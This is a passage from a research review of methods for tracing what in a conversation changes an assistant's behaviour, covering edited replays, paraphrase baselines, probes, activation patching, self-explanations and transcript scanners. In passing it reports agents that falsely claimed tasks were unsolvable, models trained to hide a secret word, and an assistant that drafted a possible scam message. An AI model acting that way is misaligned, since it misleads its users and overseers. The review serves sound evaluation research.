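In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) made smaller edits to messages from real people. Their participants solved Connect Four and Othello puzzles with coaching from GPT-5.5, which had access to the best move. Participants who explained their thinking to the assistant did better on similar puzzles later without it, while those who asked for answers did worse.

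The researchers also tested whether the phrasing of people's messages changed the help they got. They took recorded messages and had a model rewrite one feature of each, keeping the conversation history, the board and the assistant the same. For example, "Would a7 be a good move now?" became "What would be a good move now?", so the assistant had to supply a move rather than evaluate one. Other rewrites turned a question about the next move into one about the last move, such as "How did b7 turn out?"

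They replayed the same material with four assistant models. The table shows how often the reply described the board or gave the best move, before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Next move → last move: describes the board | Evaluate a move → supply a move: gives the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
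| Gemma-4-31B | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

Every change was statistically significant, although most are based on only 32 to 40 pairs of messages. The main exception is GPT-5.5's result for supplying a move, which is based on 149 pairs. In a larger set of 343 such messages, the rewrite added the best move to the reply in 155 cases and removed it in 10, so random variation between replies can't explain the effect.

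Li, Bianchi and colleagues attribute the differences in the size of the effect to each model's general tendency to give answers. This explanation fits Gemma fairly well if the effect is measured in odds. The rewrite multiplied Gemma's odds of giving the best move more than tenfold, as it did for both GPT models, although Gemma's starting rate is based on a single reply out of 40. But Claude Sonnet 5's odds rose less than threefold, so it seems to have been less responsive to this change.

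The reverse edit had a smaller effect on GPT-5.5. Rewriting a request for a move as a question about a particular move lowered the share of replies giving the best move from 94% to 74%, still well above the 46% for messages originally written as such questions. One possible reason is that people who ask for answers have probably already received several, and those answers remained in the replayed history. Replaying the same edits with the earlier answers removed would test this.

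These edits change what the user asks for and leave the tone mostly unchanged, so the study provides good evidence about directives but little about implicit feedback. It is also unsurprising that the assistant describes the board when asked about the last move. Li, Bianchi and colleagues claim only that such choices affect the assistant's immediate reply, not that they caused the participants' later performance.

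### When a rewrite changes too much

A rewrite intended to change tone can also change a message's length, content or implied request. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses paired rewrites to study AI judges, separates the measured difference into four parts:

measured difference = intended change + accidental change in content + other side effects + noise

Only the intended change is of interest, but the experimenter sees just the total.

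Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, measured some of the unwanted effects of rewriting feedback. Seven open models revised translations in response to criticism from a model. Another model rewrote the criticism in different tones, formats and levels of detail, with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. Even a rewrite that stayed close to the original wording led to revised translations that scored 1.87 points lower on a 100-point quality scale than those based on the original criticism. The main effect under study, the advantage of brief over detailed criticism, was 2.63 points. Comparing original criticism with rewritten criticism could therefore have made a general effect of rewriting look like an effect of detail. The researchers avoided this by rewriting both the brief and the detailed versions.

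Tone was the hardest feature to change without also changing the criticism. In a check of 84 rewrites, 70 fully preserved the original criticism, but only 7 of the 12 with a negative tone did. The negative rewrites often made the existing problem sound more serious, though they rarely invented an unrelated one. In one case, the original feedback was a score of 95 out of 100 for a translation and a minor point about style, but the rewrite sounded unfavorable overall. Similarly, an angrier version of "ugh, another lecture" might imply that the warnings are a bigger problem, and the assistant could reasonably respond to that.

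Length is another possible confound. The brief criticism was about 45% as long as the original, while the detailed version stayed close to the original length. Length correlated little with quality within either group, which suggests it wasn't the main cause. But Liu, Tomori and colleagues didn't test brief and detailed versions of equal length, so they can't fully separate the effect of length from that of detail. Brief comments still did better, by 1.15 points, when the critic wrote brief or detailed comments directly, with no rewriting step.

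Rewriting also tends to make casual text more formal. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models rewriting personal narratives used fewer first-person pronouns, longer words and more punctuation. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced these changes by about a third. Informal Reddit posts changed more than text already close to the models' usual style. A model asked to calm down a lowercase "ugh, another lecture" will probably also make it more formal. If the warnings then return, the cause could be the calmer tone or the added formality.

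### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

One remedy is to measure how much an irrelevant edit changes behavior. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, about seven fewer, so the 14.9% is weak evidence of gender bias by itself.

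Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the edited one and p″ the matched paraphrase, and let d measure how far the model's answer probabilities move. The quantity of interest is

average of [d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)]

If this difference isn't above zero, the edit had no more effect than an ordinary change of wording. They prefer measures based on probabilities because these can detect a real change, such as a fall in an answer's probability from 95% to 85%, even when the model's most likely answer stays the same.

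They applied this test to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 results were significant. The test can still detect real effects, since it found clear gender bias in a separate task where models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

Paraphrases look much less disruptive when a study measures the direction of change. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, had a model predict Reddit users' opinions of AI products after editing the last message from someone else in the thread. Adding arguments moved the predicted opinions by an average of 44.8% in the favorable direction, while a paraphrase moved them by −4%. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every changed answer.

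This difference matters when a researcher studies only one conversation. A single paraphrase of the complaint at turn 7 could happen to raise or lower the behavior rate, with no other conversations to average it out, so it would be better to write ten. If their rates ranged from 76% to 97%, a neutral version at 80% would be unremarkable. If they all stayed within a few points of 90%, it would be much more likely that removing the displeasure caused the drop to 80%.

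### Rewriting both versions

Another remedy is to compare two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for reward models, which score replies during training. The method is to rewrite a text to change one feature, then rewrite the result to change the feature back. Both rewrites should contain the same side effects of rewriting, so subtracting one score from the other should cancel them out.

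For an annoyed message m and a behavior rate B, the usual comparison is

B(m) − B(calm rewrite of m)

and the corrected one is

B(annoyed rewrite of the calm rewrite) − B(calm rewrite of m)

Reber and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether beginning with a vowel affected the score, which it shouldn't. One review with typos scored −7.6. The rewriting model changed the opening as instructed but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two scores would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the vowel. Rewriting the corrected text to begin with a vowel again left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect. Across the full dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed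 near zero.

The method assumes that edits in both directions have similar side effects. This is reasonable for typos, which the model fixes whatever else it is doing. It is less reasonable for tone, because Liu, Tomori and colleagues found that making criticism negative also tends to make it more severe. Rewriting a complaint to be calm and then annoyed again could exaggerate it in the same way, and that change wouldn't cancel out.

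Reber and colleagues' proof also assumes that the side effects add to the score independently of the feature under study. A chat model might break this assumption if, for example, it reacted more strongly to annoyance from a user who writes formally.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Many studies ask a language model whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this check by planting one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" becoming "always". Four judge models saw each altered sentence first in an otherwise untouched passage, then with the rest of the passage reworded. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the reworded passage. One judge mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its reasons for approval.

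Part of the difference may come from other changes in the reworded passages, since a review of 24 found possible further shifts of meaning in 20. But these shifts should have given the judges more reason to reject the passages, so they don't excuse the judges' mistakes.

Giving the judges a short checklist covering facts, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causal claims reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Scope is particularly important for "just give me the code", because a rewrite such as "From now on, please reply with only code" makes explicit how long the instruction lasts and could easily have a stronger effect at turn 20. The checklist can also make a judge too strict. One model using it rejected about 10% of passages in which only a heading had changed.

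Automatic checks can catch some other problems. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines a model judge with a rule that an edited text must have between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original. The rule works for a paragraph, but any replacement for the three-word message "ugh, another lecture" would also need exactly three words. For messages this short, an experimenter can write several versions of each edit by hand and have people who don't know the purpose of the study say what the user is asking for in each one and how annoyed the user sounds.

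## Evidence from inside the model and from its own explanations

Editing the user's words can show that a complaint changed a reply, but not how. For open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also measure what happens inside the network between the complaint and the reply. If those measurements revealed the cause directly, researchers wouldn't need to rerun edited conversations hundreds of times. Asking the model why it changed would be an even easier shortcut.

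### Measuring and changing activations

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear direction is a weighted combination of those numbers that tends to rise when some property is present, such as the truth of a statement. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect the property from the activations. In patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

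A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Patching can show that an internal state affects behavior because it changes that state and tests the result.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, combined these methods with a controlled edit. He asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby, and wrote the first answer for them, "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other. Only that token differed, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it. In each model, the token shifted activations along a direction shared across topics. Neutralizing this direction left at most 17% of the first answer's effect on the second, while neutralizing a random direction left most of it.

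The models used the direction in different ways. Ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest chat models but only 28–40% of it in models with at least 70 billion parameters. A mechanism found in a small model may therefore not work the same way in a large one.

This is good evidence about how a model's own earlier reply can influence a later one. But the edit identified the cause, and the internal measurements then showed how it affected the later reply. For the coding assistant, an experimenter could look for a similar direction by comparing activations after replies with and without warnings, then neutralize it at turn 20. The experimenter would also need to check that this didn't change how often the assistant gives warnings in a fresh conversation, because in two of Armstrong's models, neutralizing the direction shifted the answers to questions asked on their own.

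### Directions that flip during a conversation

A direction may not keep the same meaning over a whole conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model factual questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its activations as it read the answer. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answers were factual. For each question q, let φ be the regression's score for an answer, a⁺ the right answer and a⁻ the wrong one. They measured

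margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means that right answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the direction has flipped.

The first direction flipped easily. The user declared "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The margin shrank after this instruction and reversed after two exchanges in which the model gave wrong answers. Perhaps the direction tracked the answer the conversation called for, which is usually the true one. The reversal came after both the instruction and examples of obeying it, so we can't tell from the flip alone which was responsible.

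Lampinen and colleagues then included opposite-day prompts when fitting the regression, to find a direction that stayed stable under that instruction. Even this direction flipped during two role-play conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The flips affected questions about the topic of the conversation, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

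| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The fall to 63.3% on identity questions suggests that the effect can spread somewhat beyond the topic, at least when the model has been claiming to be a god.

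The researchers replayed ready-made scripts, so Gemma hadn't written its side of either conversation, but the direction still flipped. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness. This is encouraging for replay experiments, although it comes from only one conversation.

Science fiction stories had much less effect. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved the margin, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it only somewhat more. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. That fits these results, but the stories also differed from the role-plays in format and wording, so role may not be the only cause.

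One more exchange partly reversed the shift in the chakras conversation. The user told the model that it had been under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its replies, and the scripted response criticized those replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back toward the right answers but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions got worse, though accuracy on them remained about 95%. The exchange contained new information, a directive and a self-critical response, any of which could have caused the reversal. Keeping the user's message but replacing the self-criticism with a neutral response would help separate their effects.

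The researchers also tried steering, or pushing the activations along a direction to change the answer. They used a separate direction, measured before the answer, that normally made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it worked roughly as usual. An intervention that restores warnings at turn 1 could therefore have a very different effect at turn 20. The main factuality measurements came after the answer, so they don't show that the flipped direction caused the model's behavior.

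### What a moving score can show

Other probes have had trouble with conversations too. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a probe that detects whether a user has given enough information for the model to answer. After training on single messages, the probe signaled enough information one to two turns too early in 74–98% of conversations. Removing the model's own replies made the probe more accurate in one model.

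Probes trained on conversations did much better, scoring 0.925 to 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91, so a probe can score well while adding little to what the transcript already shows.

Directions may still help show when a change happened. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat display that scores six traits, including sycophancy and empathy. Each score measures how far the model's activations point along a trait's direction just before the model replies. In an experiment with 246 people, the display improved their predictions and judgments of the chatbot's behavior, and a display updated every turn helped more than a fixed one.

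The researchers checked the scores against system prompts that called for a trait at a level from 1 to 10. This tests behavior caused by a directive, and the scores might be less accurate for a change caused by a user's annoyance or a long history. If an accurate score jumped at turn 7 of the coding conversation, that would be a good reason to edit turn 7, but the cause could be the complaint, the new request or the reply just before them.

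### What helpful edits leave behind

Li and colleagues replaced one of Qwen3-14B's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." They then measured how far the replacement moved the model's internal state at the later user messages, comparing replacements that raised the final score with ones that made no difference. Those messages were identical in every version, so a difference in state had to come from the changed history.

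Within the same conversation, the helpful replacements left larger traces than the others. Trace size was measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the states, and the difference was 0.0034 (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0057). This difference is small, but it held up when the researchers also matched the positions of the replaced replies. When they pooled all the tasks, the helpful replacements appeared to leave smaller traces, because the two groups contained different mixes of tasks.

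The researchers then patched the internal state back toward its original value to see whether this undid the benefit. For tasks that turn a table into text, two sets of conversations showed loosely similar patterns across the layers. But in the layers chosen beforehand, the effect in the second set could have been zero.

No other measurement worked across tasks. The amount of attention to the replaced reply didn't distinguish helpful replacements from ineffective ones. A shift in attention toward or away from the earlier replies was significant only for tasks that call other software, and the size of the state change was significant only for programming. Blocking attention to the reply gave mixed results.

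The main comparison also left out replacements that lowered the score, so a large trace might indicate any edit that matters, whether it helps or harms. Measuring the trace requires an edited replay, which already shows whether the behavior changed.

### Instructions and examples inside the network

Internal measurements would be more useful if following an instruction looked different inside the model from copying examples, because a researcher could then check which process was active when the coding assistant left out a warning. Two studies compared these processes and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

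Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave small Llama models the same simple tasks either as instructions or as examples. For instance, a model was either told to name a country's capital or shown a list of countries with their capitals. For each form, they found the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the right answer. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even an overlap of 4 is more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

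Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found far more overlap between instructions and examples. They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task, such as "opposite" for a task about antonyms. On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads. When the researchers copied the heads' average activity into a prompt that didn't state the task, the model became more likely to perform it. The effect was similar whether the activity came from instructions or examples.

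The results are compatible because the studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues counted a head if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. Instructions and examples may well lead to a shared description of the task by partly separate routes.

If so, the timing of the measurement matters. Yang and colleagues also found that adding examples generally activated more of the shared heads, or activated them more strongly. A dozen bare replies might strengthen the same "code only" signal that the instruction produces, so by turn 20 a measurement of that signal could look much the same whichever the cause. This is speculative, because finding an antonym is much simpler than deciding whether to warn a user.

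Patching one part at a time can also understate an instruction's influence. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found that small OLMo-2 models form a summary of an instruction before they read the question it applies to. The researchers copied this summary into prompts without an instruction. Copying two layers together often improved the answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. An experimenter who patched each layer alone would miss this interaction, which is like the one between the complaint and the bare replies.

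### Tools that describe activations

Newer tools are designed to turn activations into something a person can read. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them on questions from CHIVE, their automated search for causes. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in free-form text, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labeled features.

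A predictor model read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change a given behavior. It either worked from the transcript alone or could also use one tool up to five times. The table shows AUROC for 1,294 edits to Gemma-3-27B's prompts. AUROC is the chance that an edit that changed the behavior got a higher estimate than one that didn't.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
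|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them clearly made Gemini worse. More tool calls or more text from the tools didn't change the result for Opus.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits (0.6%) that had changed the behavior. Weaker hints of a causal link were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read in the transcript.

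Some hints were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, and chose a channel called "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But the descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The same kinds of tools have worked well on models that researchers trained to hide a behavior. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually in the prompt, along with many other things that had no effect. For the coding assistant, a description that mentioned code, annoyance and warnings could be accurate whichever of the three causes was responsible.

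The test excluded patching and steering because they come close to running the edit itself. It therefore shows that reading activations with the tools tested didn't help, which is compatible with Armstrong's success in changing activations. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools could find the causal link in the activations or whether the activations don't contain it.

### Training a model to predict its own changes

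A model can also learn from the results of edits. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change its behavior, and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. They then tested the models on a type of question that wasn't in the training data. In one test, a user asked whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong and gave their own opinion. In the other, an exam question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the opinion or hint.

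The first number in each pair is the percentage of "yes" answers when the opinion or hint had made a difference, and the second is the percentage when it hadn't. A perfect score would be 100 / 0.

| Model making the prediction | User's opinion | Exam hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82 / 9 | 83 / 53 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67 / 12 | 75 / 10 |
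| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 / 0 | 19 / 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11 / 0 | 45 / 1 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32 / 3 | 62 / 3 |

Before training, the small model nearly always named the opinion or hint as the cause, and the large one rarely did. Training helped both, but the large model still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. On new questions from CHIVE itself, both trained models did about as well as Opus.

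The models seem to have improved by learning a general sense of which edits matter, rather than through special access to their own workings. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on data about themselves and on data about the other. The model that trained on the other's behavior predicted it as well as the other model did, so an outsider can apparently learn this too.

Explaining a behavior in free text is harder than answering yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write out the causes that CHIVE had found. On the opinion and hint tests, the large model's accuracy at identifying the cause rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The small model didn't improve. After training, its explanations cited the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

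On other behaviors, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong models, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Such a model might explain in detail why it stopped warning the user, but the detail would not be a reason to believe the explanation.

### Explanations in the model's own words

Even reasoning written before an answer can miss the main cause of that answer. Karvonen and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before picking two shows from a list of 14 and writing a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the start of the list, the model chose it in all 30 samples, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the show was at the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 samples. Popularity was a plausible reason to choose the show, but its position on the list had a larger effect.

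*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the reasoning of eight models when they gave opposite answers to the same question. Each model received a document with a false claim about an obscure fact. In one version, the document came after the model had answered. In the other, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. When the answers differed, the reasoning was still 96% as similar as when they matched.

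He concludes that the stated argument reveals little about the decision. But before comparing the texts, he removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which could have been the part that explained the change. The measure would also give a high score to two texts that list the same facts but draw different conclusions, so the 96% doesn't show that the explanations were false.

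How and when someone asks a model to explain itself can affect the explanation. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four leading models' reports about their internal states changed when irrelevant wording changed, although their situation was functionally the same. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. Telling them to identify the important words first made the edits more like a person's but less faithful to the model's actual decisions. Asking the coding assistant to quote the message that made it drop the warnings could similarly lead it to pick one message even if a dozen bare replies were the real cause.

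Explanations can still be informative. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they helped both people and models predict how a model would answer altered questions, though the benefit depended on how the questions were altered. An experimenter can reasonably use an explanation to choose the next edit. If the assistant attributes the missing warnings to "just give me the code", the experimenter can start by replaying the conversation without that instruction.

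## What transcripts alone can show, and where keyword searches fail

Replaying a conversation, measuring activations and asking for an explanation all require access to the model. Researchers often have only the transcripts, sometimes thousands of them. By counting carefully, they can estimate fairly well how often users gave feedback, but they can rarely tell whether it changed the model's behavior.

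### What logs establish

A transcript records what the user and the model wrote, and in what order. The order alone can rule out some causes. If the coding assistant gave its last warning at turn 5, a complaint at turn 7 can't have stopped the warnings, though it might have kept them from coming back.

Transcripts can also show how common feedback is. Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 108 real conversations. Some of the conversations came from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. The table shows how many of the labeled messages contained feedback.

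| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| 3rd | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| 4th | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| 5th or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Two of the researchers both labeled about half of the conversations and agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa = 0.70).

Liu and colleagues conclude that feedback makes up more than half of user messages at later turns, which is cautious given these counts. But their definition of feedback includes rephrased requests and requests for missing details, many of which count as directives here. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier dataset limited to conversations with feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but the 86 late messages come from at most 29 of them. Satisfied users may also stop writing sooner, which would leave mostly dissatisfied users in the later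 turns. The models mostly date from 2023, and users of current models may have less to complain about.

Labeling by hand is slow, so larger studies usually rely on software. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 16,000 sessions of people working with AI agents, half of them from the logs of an in-house assistant. About 12,100 sessions had more than one user message, and 38.7% of these had a follow-up message containing at least one of the study's search terms, such as "wrong", "error", "failed", "fix", "try again" and Chinese equivalents. Because software did all the matching, there is no agreement between annotators to report.

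This is a keyword audit, a search of transcripts for listed words or patterns that researchers use to count instructions, complaints or refusals. It can easily overcount. In a coding session, "now fix the login page" is an ordinary request and "what does this error mean?" is a question, but both contain a listed word. Longer sessions also have more chances for false matches. If each follow-up message had a 2% chance of containing a listed word for an innocent reason, the search would wrongly flag 40% (1 − 0.98²⁵) of sessions with 25 follow-ups, which is about the average number. Half of the sessions had ten or fewer user messages, so false matches at that rate wouldn't explain all of the 38.7%, but they could explain a good part of it.

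The paper also reports corrections in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message. This share should be zero, because the paper's definition counts a message as a correction only if it comes after the first message.

Lv and colleagues then used more keywords to sort the corrections by what had gone wrong. "Context loss", in which the agent supposedly forgot something, had about 7,000 matches, more than the other four categories combined. But one of its keywords is "again", so every "try again" counts as context loss, even when the agent forgot nothing.

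### Cases the search misses

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the search flags. They connect the share of sessions that a search flags to the true share:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

Lv and colleagues' keyword search put the share of multi-turn sessions in which users corrected the agent at 38.7%. The true share could be much higher or lower, because their description of the search doesn't give the word list's precision or recall. It would be 29% if precision were 60% and recall 80%, and 70% if precision were 90% and recall 50%.

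In an older study, *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues tested the keyword list that their company used to detect frustrated customers in an automated booking and reception system. The list, which consisted mainly of profanity, insults and words for negative emotions, had a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. The team measured this against labels that three in-house experts gave to 555 conversations from one week. The experts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), and the team settled the disagreements before testing the list.

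The rounded figures imply that about 180 of the conversations contained frustration and that the list found only one of them. Its perfect precision therefore seems to be based on a single conversation.

Customers' frustration mostly showed through repetition or context, and their messages averaged about three tokens. In one example, a customer can come only after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system misses this and offers the next free slot. A search for insults would miss a reply like "after six." About 8% of messages in these conversations were near-repeats, compared with 2% in a similar dataset collected under lab conditions.

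GPT-4o did far better when it read the whole conversation. Its recall was 96% and its precision 74%, so it missed about 7 frustrated customers and raised about 60 false alarms. Long negotiations over a time slot caused many of the errors, because a customer who keeps answering "no" to proposed times isn't necessarily annoyed. Adding two examples to the prompt raised precision to 92% but lowered recall to 66%, so changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

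The 96% also depends on how frustration is defined. The prompt listed repeated requests and rejected suggestions as possible signs. Since the kappa was 0.48, another team of experts might have labeled many conversations differently.

Keyword searches for a model's behavior can fail in the same way. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and other evaluators, describes agents that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity challenges. To find out whether the agents were refusing, the researchers searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading the transcripts showed that models refused in many other ways, especially across different generations, and that some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words.

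Searching for the coding assistant's warnings could lead to a similar mistake. If the assistant switched from "Warning: back up the table" to "you may want a copy of the table first", a search for "warning" would miss the new version, and a change in phrasing would look like a change in behavior.

### How missed feedback becomes a false finding

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 chats, of which 300 contain frustration. The model's behavior shifts in 60% of those 300 and in 10% of the other 700, or 250 chats in all (180 + 70). A keyword search for frustration with 1% recall and no false alarms flags three chats, about two of which contain a shift. The other 248 shifts seem to have occurred without frustration, though only 70 did.

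The table compares this search with perfect labels and with a classifier that has GPT-4o's precision and recall from the booking study.

| Method | Flagged chats | Shifts in flagged chats | Unflagged chats | Shifts in unflagged chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 300 | 180 (60%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Keyword search | 3 | about 2 | 997 | about 248 (25%) |
| Language-model classifier | 389 | 183 (47%) | 611 | 67 (11%) |

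A researcher who trusted the keyword search would conclude that 99% of the shifts were unrelated to frustration, and might well attribute them to conversation length. The search also misses nearly all of the frustrated chats. Counting them in the unflagged group raises that group's shift rate from 10% to 25%, which makes behavior without frustration look much less stable than it is.

The classifier comes much closer. About a quarter of the chats it flags are false alarms, which lower the flagged group's shift rate from 60% to 47%, so the gap between the groups is 36 points instead of 50.

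These figures are valid only if the chats each method misses are otherwise like the ones it finds. Searching for a list of insults presumably finds the angriest users, and a model may respond differently to them than to users who just repeat themselves.

### Language-model scanners

A scanner is any automated method for detecting patterns in logs. Keyword searches are scanners, but newer scanners often have a language model read each transcript and answer a question about it. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

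Using a language model doesn't guarantee good recall. With the best prompt that Liu and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the feedback in their fully labeled conversations, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were real feedback. On an easier test set, the same prompt had a recall of 69.2%. Its precision was 100%, but every message it had to classify in that set contained feedback, so false alarms were impossible.

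Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a scanner on a much larger scale in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored how well that message matched each relevant label from a set of 28. The labels included a user expressing suicidal thoughts and a chatbot implying that it is sentient.

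To check the scanner, researchers labeled 560 messages without seeing its results. The kappa between the scanner and the majority of the raters was 0.57, not far below the 0.61 among the raters themselves. Agreement varied widely between labels. Two researchers read every message that the scanner had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones.

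Reading only the flagged messages measures precision but can't show what the scanner missed. The sample of 560 included ten random messages for each label, but these hardly help with rare labels. If a few hundred messages out of nearly 400,000 express violent thoughts, ten random messages will almost never include one. A reader who sees only the three messages before each one could also miss slow changes, such as a user's replies getting shorter over twenty turns.

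A high score against human labels doesn't show that a definition is right, because the labels may leave out the same cases. Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search with a language-model scanner, which had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some models abandoned the task and claimed it couldn't be solved. They then rewrote the definition to include this as an indirect refusal.

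Scanners can also flag the right conversation for the wrong reason. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a user who wanted help rewriting a message that asked another person for a gift card. The assistant had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway, which may have helped with a scam. The judge model flagged the conversation because it took mentions of distress in the user's messages as a sign that the user might need help. The flag did catch a bad reply, but in a study of whether emotional users change a model's behavior, it could cause a user who wasn't distressed to be counted as distressed.

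### Why accurate labels still don't identify a cause

Better scanners miss fewer cases and raise fewer false alarms, but they don't solve the separate problem of inferring a cause from what they find.

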